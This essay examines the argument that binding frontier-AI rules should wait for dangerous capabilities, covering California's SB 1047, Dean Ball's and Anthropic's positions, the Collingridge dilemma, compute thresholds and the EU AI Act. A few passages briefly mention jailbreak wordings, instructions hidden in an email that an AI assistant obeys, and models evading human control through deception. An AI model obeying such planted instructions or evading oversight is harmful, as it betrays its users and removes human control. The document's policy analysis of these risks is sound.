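# The argument that binding AI rules should wait for dangerous capabilities

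## Frontier models, catastrophic risk and the rules in dispute

The premature-regulation argument is that binding rules on catastrophic AI risk should wait until AI models show dangerous capabilities. Some AI companies, legislators and policy analysts make this argument. They grant that advanced AI could one day help cause mass deaths, through an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, but they disagree with advocates of early law about timing. They argue that the danger lies with models nobody has built yet, so promises by the companies are enough for now. The dispute intensified in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047, and it depends on the meaning of a few terms.

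### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage, such as the ability to guide someone with no training in biology through making a biological weapon.

A capability threshold, or tripwire, is a level of dangerous capability, defined in advance by a developer or a government, that triggers stronger safeguards. A developer might set one at the point where a model gives a novice real help in producing a known pathogen, and then test each new model against it. Such tests are hard to design and harder to interpret, and legislators have often preferred a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They use this number as a proxy for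 capability because models have tended to improve with more training computation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A binding rule is a legal duty that a state can enforce. New York's RAISE Act will impose several from 1 January 2027. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act*. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can rewrite or drop. In September 2026 the White House drew up an Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic,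 Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for the companies to monitor their models' capabilities, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. CBS News described it as a nonbinding pledge in *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, so a signatory that ignored it would owe no fine.

### Why the dispute concerns future models

Most safety law deals with products already on sale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and full case for treating AI differently. The white paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It covers foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. It defines "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that *could* have dangerous capabilities sufficient to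 pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples are helping a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the models on the market in 2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities. But nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first to have them, so they thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation might. They defined frontier models as ones that "could" have such capabilities because many of the precautions they proposed, especially risk assessment, have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The paper can therefore be used to argue for waiting, because the models of 2023 did not appear dangerous,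 or for early rules, because the next generation might be.

They gave three reasons why such models would be hard to regulate. They called one of these the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers had reported this for modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they noted that others dispute the finding. Developers also can't test for everything a general-purpose model might do. And a model's abilities can grow after release, because users fine-tune it on new data, connect it to search engines and other software, or find better ways of prompting it. Asking a language model to reason step by step, for example, had improved its answers.

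The deployment safety problem is that a developer cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and obey. Harmful requests often look harmless, because writing propaganda takes the same skills as writing a company's internal newsletter.

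The last problem is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. The paper gives examples of how fast models spread. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for its weights (the trained parameters). Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The next month a group at Stanford used LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it, and rival developers often match a newly announced result within one or two years.

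On timing, the three problems are worse in combination than any one is alone. If a dangerous ability is discovered only after a model's weights are public, no regulator can recall them. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in a footnote that people may not learn how much containing a model mattered until it has escaped containment.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" concluded that rules should cover the development of a model as well as its use, and that self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough. It called for official safety standards, registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. It also acknowledged that over-regulation was a real risk and that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute. As a first approximation, it suggested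 identifying such models by a very large amount of training computation, perhaps more than anyone had yet used, and cited 10^26 operations as an estimate of that amount.

### California's SB 1047

The same number appeared the following year in SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. In its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill targeted catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

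The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a state agency was to update the number of operations each year, but it could not change the dollar figure except to adjust for inflation. The bill addressed "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

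The bill used computation to determine which developers had to test their models, and their duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write and follow a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

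Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, that the bill "codifies commitments" the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. If so, much of the fight was over whether a state should be able to enforce precautions that the companies already claimed to take.

Enforcement is also the part of the bill that changed most. Wiener amended it in August 2024 after objections from industry, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, summarised the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares them with the version the Assembly committee analysed in June.

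| | June 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's development cost without labour; 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of the training computation; 30% for later violations |
| When the penalty applies | Any violation | Only violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
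| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a board of five | An existing state agency, with a new board of nine |
| Compliance papers | Certificates, under penalty of perjury | Statements, with no new criminal liability |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions; full text open to the Attorney General |

The June version allowed a strong form of pre-harm enforcement, in which the state could have fined a developer for inadequate precautions even if nothing had gone wrong. Calvin said this power was dropped in response to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". After the change, a first penalty could still have reached about $10 million for a model at the $100 million floor, but a developer that skipped its tests would have owed nothing if nothing went wrong. The Attorney General could still have sought a court order against such a developer.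 Calvin called the bar for that "high but reachable", because Californian courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

The change from "assurance" to "care" matters for models whose abilities nobody can foresee. A developer facing the unexpected capabilities problem might have been unable to give an honest assurance about its model, but courts could still have judged whether it acted as a reasonable person would have in its place. They already apply that test in ordinary negligence cases. The California Legislature told them to weigh, among other factors, whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models, so the legal standard would have risen or fallen with the industry's own practices.

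The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it the next day by 29 votes to 9. The Senate had passed the earlier, stricter version by 32 to 1.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

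Anderljung and colleagues had answered both points a year earlier. They argued that a narrow model built to find toxic compounds is dangerous in a foreseeable way, and that a targeted law suits it better. They also argued that rules tied to the setting where a model is used miss the criminal or hostile government that uses a general-purpose model and belongs to no regulated sector. These replies weaken the case for regulating by setting alone, but neither shows that 10^26 operations was the right threshold.

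The message is harder to classify on timing. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and said that a California-only law might well be warranted. That is not the premature-regulation argument, at least in its plain form. But he also called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and rejected any solution not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own administration, and to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He did not specify which finding about future models would be enough to justify a law, or when anyone should produce it, so in practice he postponed the binding rules he accepted in principle.

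As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on frontier developers. A few American states have also enacted such duties. California's successor law has been in force since January, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. Congress has enacted no statute on frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other.

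## The argument and its premises

Opponents of SB 1047 used the word "premature" for several different complaints, and few of them spelled out the reasoning behind it. The letters and essays they wrote in 2024 contain the parts of an argument with five premises:

1. Present models cannot cause a catastrophe, but later ones might.
2. Rules written before the evidence is in will probably be wrong, and costly.
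3. Signs of danger will appear before any catastrophic harm.
4. Lawmakers can act in the interval between the signs and the harm.
5. In the meantime developers' conditional commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y", cover the risk.

So binding rules should wait.

The conclusion needs all of the first four premises. If present models were already dangerous, there would be nothing to wait for. If early rules did little harm and legislators could easily correct them, a cautious legislature would pass them now in case it needed them. Those two premises give a reason to wait, but waiting is safe only if signs of danger appear early enough and lawmakers respond in time. A clear warning is little use if a bill takes three years to pass, and even a legislature that can pass one in a month has to know when to start.

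The public needs developers' commitments mainly because neither warning nor response is certain. The commitments can partly make up for slow lawmakers, since a legislature can take longer if developers do hold back a dangerous model. But they cannot make up for missing signs of danger. A developer that promises stronger safeguards at some capability threshold has to notice that its model has reached the threshold, so if its tests miss a dangerous ability, both the promise and the law fail. The argument therefore depends more on the premise about signs of danger than on any other.

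### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, gave the fullest statement of the argument in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He called SB 1047 "simply premature" and wanted to wait until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly, which he said might happen soon. He argued that a later bill could be based on evidence and target the most likely risks, whereas SB 1047 was "stabbing in the dark". He noted that past AI booms had been followed by "winters", and that credible experts disagreed about whether the current boom would end the same way. He had hunches about this but did not think his or anyone else's could justify expensive public policy.

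Ball asked for "reasonable assurance" that a rule's benefits would justify its cost, a phrase he borrowed from the bill's original standard for developers. This shifted the burden of proof from the developer to the legislator, and much of the disagreement is about who should carry it. His only argument for this shift was that policy is expensive.

Most of the essay answers the objection that the evidence will arrive too late. Ball replies that anyone who makes this objection must believe three things: that models will leap from almost no ability to do harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, that those models will be uncontrolled, and that governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

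Ball found the leap "the most believable" of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size and value of the target than on the attacker's skill, and an automated search for weaknesses might find targets that are both valuable and badly defended. Likewise, a model that can help make a biological weapon could perhaps help someone make the COVID virus more harmful. Ball thought people overrated this risk, because making a weapon also takes equipment and many real-world steps. But his view of the leap was still a large concession, because if a model can go from useless to dangerous in one generation, there may be few signs along the way.

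Ball listed four ways in which control of a dangerous model could fail, and accepted that his opponents needed only one of them. First, the first dangerous model might be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Ball thought that only an open-source "jihadi" would spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then give it away. Second, developers of closed models might control them badly. He answered that these developers can watch how people use their models, and that OpenAI had announced that it had found malicious use by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, but he admitted that there were no good statistics on how quickly companies catch misuse. Third, Meta or Mistral might copy a dangerous closed model and publish the result. Ball replied that both had investors and reputations to protect, and that Meta seemed to test its models seriously. Fourth, a hostile group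 or state might build its own model, but he argued that a Californian law would not have stopped it.

The last of these replies is strong. The others are mostly judgements about the character and incentives of a few companies in 2024. Ball also left out two cases that could occur even if no company published its models recklessly. Thieves might steal a closed model's weights, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned, and monitoring the developer's own service would not reveal how the thieves used them. A model might also do serious damage while acting with little human oversight, which was one of the critical harms in SB 1047.

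Ball did not believe that governments would be indifferent to dangerous AI. During the pandemic the federal government had taken control of much of economic and daily life within weeks, and he thought it could "turn on a dime" again. Under the Defense Production Act, he wrote, it could seize a laboratory's computers, intellectual property and office furniture. California's legislature had nearly passed SB 1047 without any evidence of danger, so it would surely act if there were some. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects governments to do nothing, but it fits less well with Ball's reason for waiting, which was that a later law would be more precise. He wrote that the federal government "tends to lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. A government in that state might well act in time, but it would be unlikely to write the careful, evidence-based bill that was supposed to justify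 the delay.

### Whether all three beliefs must be certain

Ball told his opponents that they "need to believe them all". That would be right if they were predicting a catastrophe. To support a precaution, they need only think that the combination is likely enough to be worth its cost. The probability in question is a product:

P(leap) × P(uncontrolled, given a leap) × P(no timely law, given both)

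Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leap has a 50% chance and that each of Ball's four routes to an uncontrolled model has an independent 10% chance. The chance of at least one route occurring is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If governments have a 25% chance of failing to act in time, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.34 × 0.25, or about 4%. Someone who accepted these numbers would not think any of Ball's three beliefs more likely than not, but would still see a 4% chance of a catastrophe that an earlier law might have prevented. Whether 4% is enough to justify an earlier law depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and what burdens the law would impose, and Ball's test includes neither.

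The three events also affect one another. A sudden leap leaves governments less time, so it raises the chance that they act too late. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them will therefore understate the chance that all three events happen.

Ball also worded the beliefs more strongly than necessary. A government that is alarmed but takes two years to agree on a bill fails as surely as an indifferent one. The danger doesn't require a sudden leap in ability either, since a gradual rise that nobody measures would give no more warning. Ball's argument still holds in that several things have to go wrong together, and people who oppose waiting should estimate how likely each one is. His own conclusion was a claim about probability, that running out of time was "not literally impossible, but it is unlikely".

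Unlike most opponents of the bill, he also said roughly when events would test his view. He thought the next generation of models would arrive by early 2025, and that anyone who expected rapid progress towards human-level AI should expect those models to begin showing catastrophic potential. If they did not, he saw no need for large changes in regulation. If radically new abilities did come soon, he allowed that a "novel policy regime" might be necessary, but he deferred the question of how to design it.

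### Anthropic's two letters

SB 1047 would have applied to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised support if the legislature made a long list of changes. Parts of the letter read like the premature-regulation argument, since Anthropic called catastrophes "still hypothetical" and opposed broad pre-harm enforcement.

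Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company described such policies as "wet clay". A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong precautions, and the industry would be stuck with them.

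But Anthropic did not think voluntary promises were enough, so it asked for a law. It said the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that the trend in capabilities made dangerous models likely soon. Every developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, but each developer would decide what went into its own plan. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to it, even if somebody else had misused the model.

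These rules are binding, and Anthropic wanted them in 2024, but they arguably leave too much to liability. Anthropic recommended liability partly because it would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of damages is a better deterrent against a $500 million cyberattack than against a pandemic.

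Four weeks later, after Wiener had amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said it was not certain but judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and it worried that auditors would have to measure something as vague as "reasonable care".

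The August letter also contains two forecasts. Amodei thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. On those figures, serious misuse could become possible a year or more before anyone knew how to write the right precautions into law. Legislators would then have to guess at detailed rules or wait for settled science and act too late. Amodei proposed law that could adapt, such as a duty to have a safety process without a list of what the process must contain. He added that immature science is a reason for such a law as well as a reason against prescriptive ones, because the law would push companies to invest in the missing research.

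Amodei also rejected two of the premises behind waiting. He doubted that Congress would act "in the necessary window of time". He also reported that some developers had still not adopted safety frameworks, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. Anthropic strongly supported voluntary frameworks and had written its own, so its admission of these gaps counts for more than the same complaint from a critic of the industry.

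### Four senses of "premature"

Someone who calls a rule premature may mean that it is too early to enact any statute. They may mean that it is too early to specify the precautions, so a statute should leave their content open. They may mean that it is too early to enforce, so developers can have legal duties but the state should not punish poor precautions until harm occurs. Or they may mean that it is too early for the duties to apply, in which case legislators could still pass a law today that takes effect on a later date or when models reach some threshold. Only the claim that it is too early to enact a statute supports the conclusion that legislators should wait.

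Ball made that claim. Yet he noted that SB 1047 would not have applied to any model then available to the public, so the bill already postponed its main duties until larger models existed. His objection must therefore be that even a dormant rule does harm. The reason he gave was that the bill would set a precedent for regulating new technologies on the basis of speculation, and he expected many promising technologies in the coming decade. That would be a reason to hold back even if the rule itself imposed no burden.

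The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), accepted that government had an important role in regulating AI but called the bill's requirements "premature". It did not name a capability, a finding or a date that would make them timely. A coalition of trade groups was more definite in the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), saying it would support "something similar" as an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps built on safety standards that the federal AI Safety Institute had just released.

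Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected mainly that the bill's requirements could not yet be properly specified. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she complained of "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". She wrote that developers had no standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill would make them follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Lofgren and other California Democrats later repeated this point to Newsom. Supporters replied in SafeSecureAI's *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require anyone to follow the guidance, and that the federal standards agency had in any case published some in July.

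Her point about testing is harder to answer, but it also weakens the case for waiting. If the science is too immature to test reliably whether a model could help cause mass casualties, a legislature will struggle to write a sensible testing duty. But nobody can rely on tests to reveal the danger before it does harm, either.

Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo sent a second, milder letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They still saw no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law "at this time", and preferred federal controls on the physical tools people need to make weapons. But they welcomed the bill's new public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. Both are binding rules, so they objected to only part of the bill.

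Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set a very different condition. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reported that, in a 2023 interview, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Gizmodo reported that he compared regulating AI at that stage with regulating jet airliners before anyone had invented them. This condition concerns how a machine learns, but a model that doesn't learn the way a cat does might still be dangerous, for example by helping someone attack a power grid or alter a virus.

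| Speaker | Too early to do what | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Enact | A clearer demonstration of catastrophic potential |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Enact these requirements | Not stated |
| CCIA and its coalition | Enact this year | The next year, perhaps with federal standards to build on |
| Newsom | Enact this bill | An "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems |
| Lofgren | Specify, and therefore enact this bill | Better tests and further study |
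| Anthropic, July | Specify; enforce before harm, with narrow exceptions | Established best practices |
| Anthropic, August | Specify in detail | Perhaps two to three years |
| LeCun | Enact | A design that can learn as well as a cat |

None of them proposed the remaining option, a statute passed at once whose duties would begin later.

Supporters of the bill started from the same premise about future models and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that the severe risks would come from "the next generation of AI" and called SB 1047 the "bare minimum". They pointed out that it had no licensing regime and that developers would not need a government agency's permission to train a model. In a separate article, Bengio (2024) added that the bill's requirements were light and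 let developers assess their own risks. If he was right that the requirements were light, a mistaken early rule would have done less harm than Ball and the Chamber feared.

### Denial of the risk and preference for federal law

Some opponents who called the bill premature would not have supported it later either. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of advocacy groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said that nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Ball wanted evidence that a model *could* cause a catastrophe, but a legislature that waited for real examples would act only after a catastrophe had happened. The coalition also argued that laws against the people who misuse AI could deal with any misuse. The copy published by the think tank R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB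 1047* (2024), called the regulation of model development the bill's fundamental problem, an objection that new evidence about capabilities would not remove.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a similar argument. It told Wiener that this was "the worst time" to burden the industry, because Chinese companies were catching up, but it did not suggest a better time. Its main objections were that it is already a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or mount large cyberattacks, and that American regulation has traditionally begun when a product reaches consumers. The firm gave one good example of how early rules become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by a computing speed that today's smartphones would exceed. SB 1047 allowed for this by letting an agency revise its compute threshold, but the firm objected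 that the agency would have too much discretion.

LeCun's position is closer to denying the risk than to Ball's. In 2023 he told an audience that it was "just preposterous" to think people would accidentally build a superintelligence that escaped their control (Fortune, 2023). He thought even debating existential risk was premature, whereas Ball thought clear evidence of danger might come soon and would justify a law.

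Preferring federal law is also different from arguing for delay. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 because it wanted Congress and federal agencies, which have the expertise in national security, to regulate frontier models. It did not say that the time was wrong. A good federal statute passed the next day would have met OpenAI's objection but not Ball's. Many opponents used both arguments together, so the two are hard to tell apart. The Chamber used the word "premature" in the same sentence as its complaint about duplicated federal efforts. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework should rest on "empirical data" and that the issue belonged at the federal level.

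In practice, leaving the matter to Congress in 2024 also meant waiting. OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported. It said they would back the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen the country's AI workforce. It did not mention a safety duty for developers in any of them. KQED reported that when SB 1047 was vetoed, no congressional committee had passed anything of its scope and scale.

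## Whether rules written early are worse rules

The case against early rules is that they are more likely to be wrong and are hard to correct. To write a rule, legislators have to decide which models it covers, which precautions developers must take, or which tests count as evidence of safety. If nobody yet knows which definition, precaution or test works, they have to guess. Companies then build their procedures around the guess, officials get used to enforcing it, and correcting it may take another statute. Anthropic had this in mind when it warned against writing immature practices into law.

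Let p be the chance that a rule is wrong, h the harm it does each year until someone corrects it, t the number of years that takes, and c the burden of correcting it. The expected loss from error is then p × (h × t + c). Opponents of SB 1047 argued mainly that its rules were likely to be wrong. They may have been right, but a rule with an 80% chance of being wrong can still have a low expected loss if the mistake does little harm or an agency can fix it in a month.

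### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. One of his examples was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

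The dilemma supports both sides of the dispute over timing. Early ignorance is a reason to wait, but changing anything becomes harder later. Anyone who cites the dilemma in favour of waiting has to explain why control will still be possible by then.

Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge recommended decisions whose errors come to light quickly and make little difference to the outcome. He also wanted a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He was writing about technologies, such as the choice between a few huge power stations and many small ones, but the advice also applies to statutes. Legislators who cannot make a rule less likely to be wrong can still choose one whose errors would do little harm, show up quickly and be easy to correct.

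Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that a new technology often carries a familiar risk. If a new factory process emits a known pollutant, regulators already know what to measure and how to limit it. With nuclear power and civil aviation, nobody could reliably calculate the chance of disaster, so engineers and operators built in several layers of safeguards. Parson granted that some of these might prove excessive, but he counted both industries as successes. When biologists began combining DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, a moratorium halted the research while experts assessed the danger, and the work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The moratorium was strict and was imposed when almost nothing was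 known about the risk, but it did little harm because it was temporary.

AI lacks some of the advantages those cases had. Nuclear plants are few, and public funders had strong control over the DNA research. Parson placed AI among technologies so diffuse and hard to define that rules can easily cover the wrong things. He noted that researchers had easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. If he is right, the most likely flaw in early AI rules is a poor definition of what they cover.

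### How compute thresholds aged

Legislators have most often used compute thresholds to define which models their rules cover. SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for general-purpose models subject to extra duties. Both thresholds depend on training computation being a good guide to ability. In 2023 Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who had run workshops on frontier regulation, thought such thresholds useful but warned that new methods might use computation differently or need less of it.

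That began to happen around the time California's legislature passed SB 1047. Developers usually train a language model in two stages, first on a vast body of text (pre-training) and then on narrower material that improves its behaviour and skills (post-training). Around September 2024 they found much better post-training methods, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then had used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods let developers cut pre-training computation roughly tenfold without losing performance.

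Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Had GPT-5 followed that pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

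Epoch AI illustrated the saving with a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it could have applied to the $202 million model but not to the $22 million one, despite their equal performance. The state agency could not have lowered the dollar threshold, so correcting the mistake would have required a new statute.

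A tenfold gain in efficiency would have weakened the EU's threshold less than California's. A model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations would now need about 2 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but still above the EU's. A lower threshold leaves more room for progress in efficiency, but it also covers more harmless models. Epoch AI's tenfold figure is a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark.

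Reasoning models also use more computation after training. A model that works on a question for longer often gives a better answer, so users can get more ability out of it without further training. A training threshold excludes this later computation, so two models with the same training total can differ in ability.

Even the total computing used to train a model is open to dispute. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a small one, and Epoch AI noted that it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total. A company close to a legal threshold would prefer to leave it out. Toner and Fist compared this with the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

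The link between computation and ability has weakened but not disappeared. In 2025 Epoch AI thought the low-compute gains from post-training could not last much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with more computation than GPT-4.5. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training computation, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the period. Some of the models from those large runs did not clearly beat smaller rivals. A threshold high enough to single out the largest runs would have missed many of the best models. This is good evidence for premise 2 where the legislature itself sets the threshold.

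### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by use and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as those used for hiring and credit assessment. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators added such a chapter before the act became law in 2024. The legislators noticed the gap in time, and they already had a bill to which they could add the missing rules.

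The high-risk duties, which had been in the text from the start, had more trouble and were delayed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

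The legislators blamed delays in setting up national authorities and the late arrival of technical standards, which were meant to show companies how to comply. They did not claim that the required precautions had turned out to be wrong, so their reasons point to a narrower fault than premature regulation. Passing the act later might not have helped, because the standards spell out the act's duties, and nobody could have finished them before those duties were settled. The mistake was to set a start date without knowing when the standards would be ready.

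Other amendments in the Omnibus support premise 2 more directly. The legislators admitted that the act's definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for companies to apply and might make too many systems high-risk. They narrowed it to exclude systems meant only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. They also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, because it did not suit every company and burdened small ones. They banned AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, because such systems had come into wide use after the act passed.

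These corrections took effect about two years after the act entered into force. The European Commission proposed amending the act on 19 November 2025, the date of its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Parliament approved the amended text the following June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Eight months is fast for a statute, so early rules are not always hard to change. Most of these changes eased the burden on companies, though, and a proposal to tighten their duties might have moved more slowly.

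The postponement delayed the older high-risk rules but not the chapter on general-purpose models, which negotiators added late to cover the newest technology. One likely reason is that developers of these models can rely on a code of practice and answer only to the Commission, so they did not have to wait for the missing standards or for national authorities. How much a rule depends on supporting standards and institutions may matter as much as how new the technology is.

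### What compliance has cost

Premise 2 also includes the claim that early rules are costly, and the evidence for this is thin. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council described the burden of compliance as "heavier than expected" but gave no figure in explaining why. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That forecast covers a package of changes to digital law, including rules on data and cybersecurity reporting, and does not show what the AI Act has cost. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* called the package's estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and noted that the package lacked a comprehensive assessment of its effects.

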